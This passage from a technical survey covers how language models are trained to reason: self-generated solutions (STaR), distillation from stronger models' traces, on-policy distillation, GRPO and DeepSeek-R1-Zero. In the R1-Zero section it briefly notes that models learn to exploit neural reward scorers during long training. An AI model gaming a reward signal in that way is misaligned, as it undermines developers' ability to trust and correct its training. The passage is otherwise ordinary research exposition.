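| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| The same, then trained on the traces | 42.2 | 42.6 |

After the training, writing steps no longer hurt performance, but the larger model still did no better with steps than without them. Another comparison used T5, the base model of Flan-T5, trained only on the traces. When writing steps, this model beat Flan-T5 by 3.9 points at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger, although Flan-T5 had trained on about eight times as many records. When answering directly, it was about two points worse at both sizes. Training on one kind of record mainly improved responses of that kind.

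The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of traces. Training on 10,000 traces spread over all 1,060 tasks gave better results on BIG-Bench Hard than training on 180,000 traces from the nine original datasets. This is consistent with the model learning when and how to write steps, which takes few examples per task, though wider coverage could also teach it more methods.

### Solutions the model writes itself

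A developer who has questions and answers but no worked solutions can have the model write them. The simplest method, rejection sampling, generates attempts and discards those with wrong answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) repeated this over many rounds and added a way to learn from problems the model fails. The following example of one round uses invented problems and attempts.

1. The model sees a few solved examples and attempts each training problem. A library has lent 60 books, a fifth of its collection, and the model correctly works out 5 × 60 = 300. On the school problem it writes: "Half the school does not study music. Half of 834 is 417, so the school has 834 + 417 = 1,251 students." A bakery has sold 90 loaves, three-quarters of its stock, and the model takes three-quarters of 90 and answers 67.5.
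2. A filter compares the final answers with the correct ones. It keeps the library and school attempts and rejects the bakery attempt.
3. The model tries the bakery problem again with the correct answer, 120, marked in the request. It now writes that a quarter of the stock is 30 loaves and 4 × 30 = 120. This attempt passes the filter and enters the training set without the hint.
4. Finetuning starts afresh from the original model, using all three records. The finetuned model then makes the attempts for the next round.

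The school attempt should not have passed. A third of the school doesn't study music, not half. If half didn't, the school would have 1,668 students. The final answer is correct only because the number of students who don't study music, 417, happens to be half of the 834 who do. Training on this record makes the model more likely to add half whatever the fraction. If the 834 students were three-quarters of the school, a model that added half would still answer 1,251 instead of 1,112.

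The hint is a form of privileged context. Unlike a self-distillation teacher, the model writes a complete solution with access to the hint and then trains on that text.

Zelikman and colleagues connect the filter to reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer a* and 0 for any other, the expected reward J on a problem is the probability p(a* | x) from the first section. Its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

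∇J = E[ 1[a = a*] · ∇ log p(r, a | x) ]

where the average runs over the model's own attempts. The bracket is zero for a wrong answer, which removes that attempt just as the filter does. For a correct answer, what remains is the direction in which supervised finetuning on that attempt would move the weights. STaR only approximates this, because it uses the model's most probable attempt in place of a random sample and trains on the same batch for many steps. Nothing in the gradient separates a sound trace from a lucky one.

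The experiments used GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with answer-only examples | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Finetuning on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model 30 times as large that was finetuned on answers only. Zelikman and colleagues report the best result over all rounds, which slightly inflates STaR's score, but its lead over answer-only finetuning of the same base model is large.

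The results on addition are harder to explain as elicitation. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One round with hints raised two-digit accuracy to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. Nobody measured how often the original model would have succeeded over many attempts, so it may already have had some of this ability. Zelikman and colleagues found that the method failed with GPT-2, a weaker model, even on arithmetic.

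Traces that reach the right answer by luck are a bigger problem when guessing is easy. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guesses at random passes the filter a fifth of the time. Some of the traces that passed only repeated what the question asked for and asserted that the chosen option fitted. Sampling more randomly produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and models trained on those traces were consistently worse. In arithmetic, the working these models wrote eventually became meaningless.

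Open-ended writing has no single correct answer for a filter to check against. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) therefore starts from a finished text known to be good, such as one by a human author, and constructs reasoning that could have led to it.

### Can people write the solutions instead?

When Zelikman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare explanations of correct CommonsenseQA answers, the crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign that it is hard to get good explanations from people, not that GPT-J reasons at a human level.

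In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 50 competition mathematics problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a thinking model, and from volunteers who had once competed in mathematics. They finetuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested the resulting models on 256 contest problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

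| Training data | Solutions | Average tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking model's traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human-written, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary model, prompted to think aloud | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |

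Finetuning the base model on 20 of the thinking model's traces gave 17.1%, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model trained for mathematics. Putting the same 20 traces in the base model's prompt gave only 5.4%. This is a rare direct comparison of prompting and finetuning with the same material, though the prompt, at roughly 70,000 tokens, may have been too long for the base model to use well.

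The volunteers had tried hard to write useful solutions. In the first version, they recorded their thinking in far more detail than a textbook would. In the second, they added labelled stages, including a "But wait..." where an approach failed. They began the third with simple special cases, and in the fourth they put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of the revisions improved on the first version's pass@1.

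Du and colleagues then varied the thinking model's traces to find out what made them effective. Traces that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones (21.2%). Removing the ten most common phrases, such as "but wait", made little difference (18.7%), as did changing the difficulty of the problems or using only 10 different problems. Longer traces helped slightly, with a peak of 23.3% at about 6,000 tokens.

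Their explanation is that several people wrote the human solutions in different styles, and 50 examples are too few to learn from when the styles vary so much. The gain from having a model edit the solutions fits this explanation, since editing made their structure more uniform. But editing also cut them to less than half their length and brought the wording closer to what a language model would write. The base model and the thinking model both belong to the Qwen family, so the thinking model's traces may have been more familiar to the base model. A fair test of the style explanation would use many solutions by one person.

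These results suggest that the successful traces mostly elicited ability the base model already had. Fifty solutions can't teach much mathematics, especially when their answers are wrong, and the volunteers' solutions to the same problems didn't bring the same benefit. Du and colleagues found that, after the same training, versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters did no better than the 72-billion-parameter baseline, but such small models could have improved without beating a much larger one.

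### Losing the trace by training on answers

Many companies finetune a thinking model on their own questions and answers, which rarely include reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four thinking models on chemistry questions. The target responses contained an explanation and an answer, but no separate reasoning trace before them.

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces on chemistry questions altogether, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Mathematics was also affected. After training in its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace on only 60% of GSM8K questions, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote a valid trace, which implies an accuracy of about 53% when it didn't. Some of this gap may arise because the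 questions without valid traces were harder, but the model had clearly kept the ability to reason and become less likely to use it.

The outcome depended on whether the developer represented the missing trace with an empty thinking block or left the block out. With no block, Llama-R1-8B kept none of its traces in chemistry and 58% on GSM8K. With an empty block, it kept 71% in chemistry and 100% on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B did better without the block, so neither format is always safe.

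When the tokens of an empty reasoning block count toward the loss, the model learns to open the block and close it at once. Keeping the block in the training record but excluding it from the loss avoids this. With this change, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept most of their traces on GSM8K and far more than before on chemistry, though Qwen3-8B's best chemistry accuracy was only 44% to 47%. Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini preserved reasoning better in some models, but left Olmo-3-7B with valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems. Twist and colleagues checked whether traces were present and complete, but not whether they were sound.

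*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for a model that decides whether to intervene. Training on the decision alone improved its direct decisions but suppressed its reasoning, and neither prompting nor prefilling the start of the response restored faithful reasoning. Another version kept the model's own reasoning traces in the training examples but applied the loss only to the decision. This preserved the reasoning but did not help with difficult cases, perhaps because the training set included only traces that already led to the right decision.

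Leaving out the reasoning does not always hurt performance on the training task itself. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a study of monitoring industrial equipment, training without written reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2% but slightly improved Ministral-8B's. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) found severe losses on some tasks that involve analysing scientific arguments, but almost none on classifying evidence or writing rebuttals. *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability* (2025) trained an ordinary model on only the answers from a reasoning model's responses. The trained model's scores in mathematics, science and coding improved, but it may have become worse at following exact instructions.

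### Finetuning as preparation for reinforcement learning

Finetuning on long traces also affects the reinforcement learning that usually follows it. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an open dataset of 46,000 mathematics problems with responses from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger thinking model. This raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.2% to 48.5%.

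The supervised loss rewards only the given response, so longer training makes the model overconfident and its attempts less varied. Reinforcement learning then has fewer different solutions to learn from. Rewarding uncertainty at every token did not help, because it also made the model less certain of facts and numbers.

Wang, Gu and colleagues instead added a second term to the loss, which pulls the model towards a slowly updated copy of itself with flattened probabilities:

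q(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/τ)

A temperature τ above 1 narrows the gaps between token probabilities but keeps their order. With τ = 1.5, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.19. The method flattens most where the copy is uncertain, often at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and changes confident predictions very little. The method raised the average after finetuning from 48.5% to 51.0%. After reinforcement learning, its advantage over ordinary finetuning grew to 5 points.

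## Training on a stronger model's reasoning

Trace distillation trains a student model on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. Du and colleagues got a large gain from 20 traces written by a thinking model, and other teams have trained on more than a million. In a more recent variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the stronger model scores each token.

### The pipeline

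Trace distillation has four steps. On the school problem they would go as follows.

1. The developer chooses problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check.
2. The teacher responds to each problem one or more times. A thinking model might work out that one third of the school is 417, arrive at 1,251, and then confirm that two-thirds of 1,251 is 834.
3. A filter removes bad responses. It can compare the final answer with 1,251, or drop traces that mix languages.
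4. The developer finetunes the student on the problem and the whole response, including the trace, with the ordinary supervised loss.

The student sees only text, not the teacher's probabilities, but the text is enough to pull it towards them. The forward KL divergence between teacher p_T and student p_θ splits into two parts:

D(p_T ‖ p_θ) = E_{y ~ p_T} [log p_T(y | x)] − E_{y ~ p_T} [log p_θ(y | x)]

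Only the second part depends on the student's weights. The supervised loss on sampled responses estimates it, except that the loss is divided by length. Filtering out the teacher's wrong answers changes the target slightly. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, filtering multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1.25.

### Early results

In 2022, prompts with worked examples did little to improve small models' reasoning. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues tested whether finetuning could do better in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022). They had the largest PaLM model write reasoning traces for the GSM8K training problems. They included the correct answer in each prompt, which raised the share of traces with the right answer from 60% to 79%. They then discarded the traces with wrong answers and finetuned T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on the rest.

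Training the student on PaLM's traces raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 8.11% to 21.99%. The paper describes the 8.11% baseline as finetuned on answers alone in one place and as not finetuned in another, so it is unclear what the traces are being compared with. Training on steps that people had written for the same problems gave 19.94%, so most of the gain came from training on steps at all and little from the choice of teacher. PaLM's traces had a clearer advantage when a calculator corrected the student's arithmetic, with 38.21% against 26.99% for the human-written steps. The student had evidently learned to set up many calculations that it could not carry out.

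In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) finetuned OPT-1.3B on reasoning written by a version of GPT-3. OPT-1.3B is so small that prompting it to reason step by step left it near or below chance on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives its accuracy in percent after finetuning, with wrong answers removed from the training data.

| Training data | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
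|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| One trace per question | 68.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| 30 traces per question | 67.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 |

Sampling many traces per question helped a great deal on two of the three datasets. With only one trace per question, the OpenBookQA student did worse than a student trained on answers alone. Going from 30 traces to 50 made almost no difference. Li, Hessel and colleagues also tried keeping only the most varied traces, or those the teacher considered most probable, but a random selection also did well, so the number of traces seems to matter in itself.

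People had no clear preference between the student's reasoning traces and those of a GPT-3 model about 100 times its size, although the larger model was more accurate in most cases.

### R1's student against reinforcement learning

Trace distillation became much more important once thinking models existed. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the release of models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which let users see their long traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning and released it together with six smaller students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students were trained only by supervised finetuning, on 800,000 samples produced with R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

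DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could perform as well without a teacher. It trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, and compared it with the student built on the same base. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
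| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Finetuning on R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The student scored higher on every test. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 attempts raised the other model's score only to 60.0%, well below the student's score on a single attempt. A difference in consistency therefore does not fully explain the gap.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. R1 is a far larger model, and DeepSeek had to train it by reinforcement learning before it could produce traces for smaller models to copy. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

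### Hundreds of traces or a million

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIMO* that a few hundred examples are enough to teach step-by-step reasoning if the base model already knows the mathematics. They started with tens of millions of problems, used strong models to remove the easy ones, and kept 817. They then chose solutions that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and checked their own results. Most of the candidate solutions they describe came from reasoning models and other language models, but some came from people.

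Finetuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 817 examples raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 72.8%, compared with 58.3% after training on an early OpenThoughts set of 114,000 examples. Some of the ten benchmarks were in Chinese, although the training data was not.

Three further experiments examined what mattered.

- **Quality of the solution.** On the same 500 problems, the best-rated solutions beat the worst-rated by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH-500.
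- **Difficulty of the problem.** Training on 500 past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on 500 easy ones, with R1 writing the solutions for both.
- **The model's earlier training.** Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size that had seen less good mathematical data, reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 after training on the same 817 examples.

The last result is the paper's best evidence for elicitation, because the same examples were far more useful to a model that had already learned the mathematics. But it compares only final scores, and part of the gap would have existed without the finetuning. The effort was also greater than 817 examples would imply, because choosing those problems required running several strong models on a very large pool.

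Guha and colleagues instead ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a large dataset. In most experiments, they changed one step of the pipeline, generated 31,600 examples and finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

The choice of problems made a large difference. Drawing code questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, while mixing sixteen sources gave 36.4%. Selecting the questions that a language model rated hardest, or answered at greatest length, raised mathematics and code scores by about four to six points compared with selecting at random.

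Sampling 16 responses to each question in a smaller set worked about as well as sampling one response to each of many questions. This is a weaker claim than Li, Hessel and colleagues made, because the total number of examples stayed the same. But it means a developer who has run out of good problems can still make the dataset 16 times larger by sampling 16 responses to each one.

Filtering out bad answers brought no significant gain. In mathematics, students trained on a random half of the responses averaged 41.6%, and those trained on responses that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0%. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the stronger R1, which beat it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions. Students that learned mathematics from QwQ-32B's traces averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for R1's.

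The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's own student of that size. Guha and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising with the amount of data, and that a 7-billion-parameter student did better with their data than with LIMO's or with s1's, another set of about a thousand examples. The two results are compatible, because a few hundred traces may be enough to make a strong 32-billion-parameter model reason at length, while a smaller student keeps improving with hundreds of thousands more. Those later gains are hard to explain if the student learns only a format.

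### Structure against content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what a student model learns from reasoning traces if those with wrong answers do no harm. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, they damaged a set of 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. Before training, the model averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests.

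| Training traces | Average afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, all correct | 66.3 |
| Replaced by traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

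Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning hardly matters compared with its structure. By structure they mean how each step follows from the last, including where the model checks its work, gives up on an approach or goes back. Shuffling the steps removes most of the gain, even though it keeps nearly all of the content. Imitating surface features is not enough. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used words like "wait" 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much as before, but it was not much more accurate.

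The conclusion goes too far, since the model in the row with all digits replaced could no longer do mathematics at all. Performance probably drops suddenly between 70% and 100% because the correct digit stops being the most common one. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, since some random digits happen to be right, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies still considers the correct digit by far the most likely. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and there is nothing to learn. Traces with wrong final answers likewise contain many correct steps. The student can therefore tolerate a lot of error as long as the right content remains more common than any particular mistake.

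Li, Cao and colleagues also tested LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. With 17,000 traces from R1, ordinary finetuning raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%, and LoRA was competitive while updating fewer than 5% of the parameters. Earlier research had found that LoRA is poor at teaching new knowledge, so its success here suggests that the student mostly learned how to organise knowledge it already had.

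### When the teacher is too strong

Small students may not be able to learn from a very strong teacher's solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, finetuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 problems. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Another used two ordinary teachers that differed only in size, with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent, for some of the Qwen2.5 students.

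| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short traces, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long ones. Llama models showed the same pattern. The size of the teacher mattered less for the small students, and only the smallest clearly did better with the small teacher. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short ones raised its score to 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone.

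Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models don't know enough about the subject to follow longer reasoning. They found a much smaller gap in a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than in a general one. That may also explain why DeepSeek's smallest student did so well after training on R1's long traces. It started from a mathematical model, and it had about a hundred times as much training data. Some of the gap may come from the test settings, which always chose the most probable next token and stopped output at 16,000 tokens. Long traces are more likely to loop or be cut off under those settings.

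### Letting the student write

All of these students were trained on text the teacher wrote, so, as with ordinary prompt distillation, they can go astray when they continue their own text. Suppose an average of one in every 2,000 tokens a student writes is one the teacher would never write. The student has a 90% chance of finishing a 200-token answer without such a token, but less than a 1% chance of finishing a 10,000-token trace without one. The first such token also makes further ones more likely.

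On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own attempts. It works as it does for distilling a prompt, except that the teacher is a more capable model and needs no privileged context. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives a simple version in which each token y_t of the student's attempt earns the reward

log p_T(y_t | x, y_{<t}) − log p_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t})

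This reward, averaged over the student's attempts, is the negative reverse KL divergence. A token gets a negative reward if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does, and training then makes the student less likely to produce it.

The lucky attempt at the school problem from the previous section shows how this reward differs from a filter on answers. The attempt began "Half the school does not study music" but still reached the correct answer, 1,251, so a filter would keep it. Suppose the student gave "Half" a probability of 0.3 at that point, and the teacher gave it 0.003. The reward for that word is log(0.003/0.3), or −4.6, which penalizes the student where the reasoning goes wrong. Given that start, the student and teacher would assign similar probabilities to the arithmetic that follows, so its reward is near zero.

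Thinking Machines observed the same pattern in a real attempt. The answer to a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan was zero, because the cubes melt, but the student treated it as a sum. The teacher most heavily penalized the words that began the misleading lines of thought. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from everything before it.

The method also takes little compute, because the small model generates all the text. Since the reward doesn't depend on the final answer, training can use short or incomplete attempts.

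### The replication of October 2025

Thinking Machines set out to reproduce a result from the Qwen3 team. According to the team's figures, which Thinking Machines quotes, an 8-billion-parameter student trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

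For the replication, the company finetuned Qwen3-8B-Base on traces for 400,000 problems from the OpenThoughts data, which brought its accuracy to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, with some 77,000 prompts. During the finetuning, after the first 50,000 to 100,000 problems, accuracy had risen in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. If that trend had continued, finetuning on more traces would have required about 2 million problems in total to reach 70%. The table compares the extra computation, in floating-point operations, for going from 60% to 70% by each method.

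| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying more traces | about 70 (projected) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation needs about a ninth of the computation that finetuning on the teacher's traces does if the traces already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them first. The teacher's share of the computation in distillation runs well in parallel, so Thinking Machines estimates that distillation takes closer to an eighteenth of the GPU time when the traces already exist.

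These ratios rest on a projection rather than a second training run. For reinforcement learning, the comparison used the Qwen developers' figure, from a slightly different starting point, instead of a new run. The saving also applies only to the last stage, and most of the computation in the whole process still went into the 400,000 copied traces. The company had chosen Qwen3-32B as the teacher and counted that model's computation, but it actually used Qwen3-8B, which was better trained than the student but no bigger, and which worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

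In another experiment, Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The company explains that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, which a student with a teacher can skip. Reinforcement learning was still needed to train the teacher.

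The student also roughly matched its teacher after practicing on only one problem, a limit involving cube roots, which it attempted 5,120 times. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the student must have mainly learned a way of working from its teacher and applied it to knowledge that the base model already had.

With reverse KL, the student can learn only from tokens that it sometimes writes, so a useful step that it never writes is never rewarded. Thinking Machines therefore first trains the student to copy traces, which can introduce new kinds of steps, and then uses on-policy distillation to choose among them.

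### How laboratories used it in 2026

By mid-2026, on-policy distillation was a standard part of training at several laboratories. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of their technical reports, found that its main use had shifted from shrinking a large model to combining several models of the same size.

Skills learned in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next. To address this in DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or code, and then trained one student on its own attempts while the experts graded them. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers named this method multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and *MOPD* (2026) is a separate study of it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten such teachers.

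GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore abilities that later training had weakened. Thinking Machines had tested this idea on a smaller scale. It finetuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary conversations, which raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its IF-Eval score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the IF-Eval score back up to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%.

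### When the traces are hidden

Several developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so outsiders can't train on the full traces. On-policy distillation is usually impossible too, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. The developers can still use both methods on their own models, but everyone else needs teachers with open weights or visible traces, such as R1 and QwQ.

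When Li, Cao and colleagues kept only the final write-up in their experiments on damaged traces, the student did worse than before training, even though the write-up still explained the solution step by step. A clean solution leaves out the dead ends and corrections that the student would otherwise learn from.

Distillation is still possible when the teacher's reasoning traces are hidden. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, trained student models without access to those traces. Their method scored highest in 14 of 16 comparisons with three published alternatives and raised the students' mathematics and coding scores by 3.7 to 16.3 points.

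## Reinforcement learning, and how much of its gain was already in the base model

A developer with no stronger model to copy can train a model on its own attempts, as long as a program can check the answers. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards only traces the model itself wrote, so it is a good test in the dispute over whether training teaches new reasoning or elicits what the base model could already do. If the base model could already write such traces, training may only have made them more common.

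### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One update on the school problem would go as follows.

1. The model writes a group of attempts. Here, four attempts end in 1,251, 1,002, 1,668 and 556.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The algorithm turns each reward r_i into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group. These are 0.25 and 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each.
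4. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

An older algorithm, PPO, compares each attempt with a prediction from a second network, which the developer must also train. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computation. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with groups of four attempts on a single consumer graphics card.

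Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If three of the four attempts had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. The full objective also limits how far the model can move:

J(θ) = E (1/G) Σ_i [ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i ) − β D(p_θ ‖ p_ref) ]

G is the size of the group, and ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. When ε is 0.2, making the correct attempt more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit. The last term keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, p_ref.

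Like the filter in STaR, GRPO rewards a correct answer reached by luck as much as one reached by sound reasoning, but it also learns from wrong attempts, which the filter discards.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a large base model without first finetuning it on traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model was prompted to reason first and then answer, marking each part with tags. A response received one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such scores during long training.

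Training took 10,400 updates, each on 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over sampled answers raised it to 86.7%. The reasoning traces grew steadily to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length to 65,536 tokens. Response length and accuracy then both jumped, so the old limit had probably been cutting off useful reasoning.

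The model also began to reconsider its steps more often, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In the middle of one algebra problem it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the derivation again. DeepSeek presents these habits as strategies the model developed by itself. But their rise in frequency can't show whether they were new or just rare in the base model.

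R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of conversational traces. During reinforcement learning, it also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and this reward slightly lowered accuracy.

### Two tokens in place of training

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for a very small change that would make a base model perform like its trained counterpart. Starting Olmo-3-7B's response with two tokens, a blank line and "Okay", raised its score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% scored by a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. Starting Qwen3-14B's response with "Alright," raised its score from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained counterpart.

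Picking openings by their test scores would have inflated these results, so Wang and colleagues chose them without using any answers. They took the 20 short openings that the model was most likely to write on 100 training problems. With each opening, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems and measured how much the final answers disagreed:

H = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the share of responses that gave answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69. After discarding openings that often led to no answer, they kept the one with the lowest average H. An opening that led to the same wrong answer every time would also do well on this measure, but that doesn't seem to have happened. The opening chosen for Olmo-3-7B came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 on MATH-500.

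Next, they ran GRPO for 300 steps on both models. This raised the probability of the chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models' predictions differed most over the first two tokens and were largely the same after that. When the base version of Olmo-3-7B continued from an opening written by the trained version, it was about as accurate as the trained version. Fixing the opening gave about the same gain as 100 steps of training for Olmo-3-7B and 50 for Qwen3-14B, and further training with the opening fixed added little.

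Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain from "Okay", although this opening also lengthened Olmo-3-7B's responses from 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average. Some other openings produced responses twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored below the base model with no fixed opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length and scored them again, "Okay" was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

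The opening seems to set a style for the whole response. Phrases that check earlier work appeared in 97% of responses beginning with "Okay" and 5% of those beginning with "To". The word also has to come early. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71% accuracy, but inserting it at the start of a later one gave 23% to 30%, worse than leaving it out. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports a related effect in models already trained to reason, which wrote longer traces on GSM8K when forced to begin with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First".

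### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

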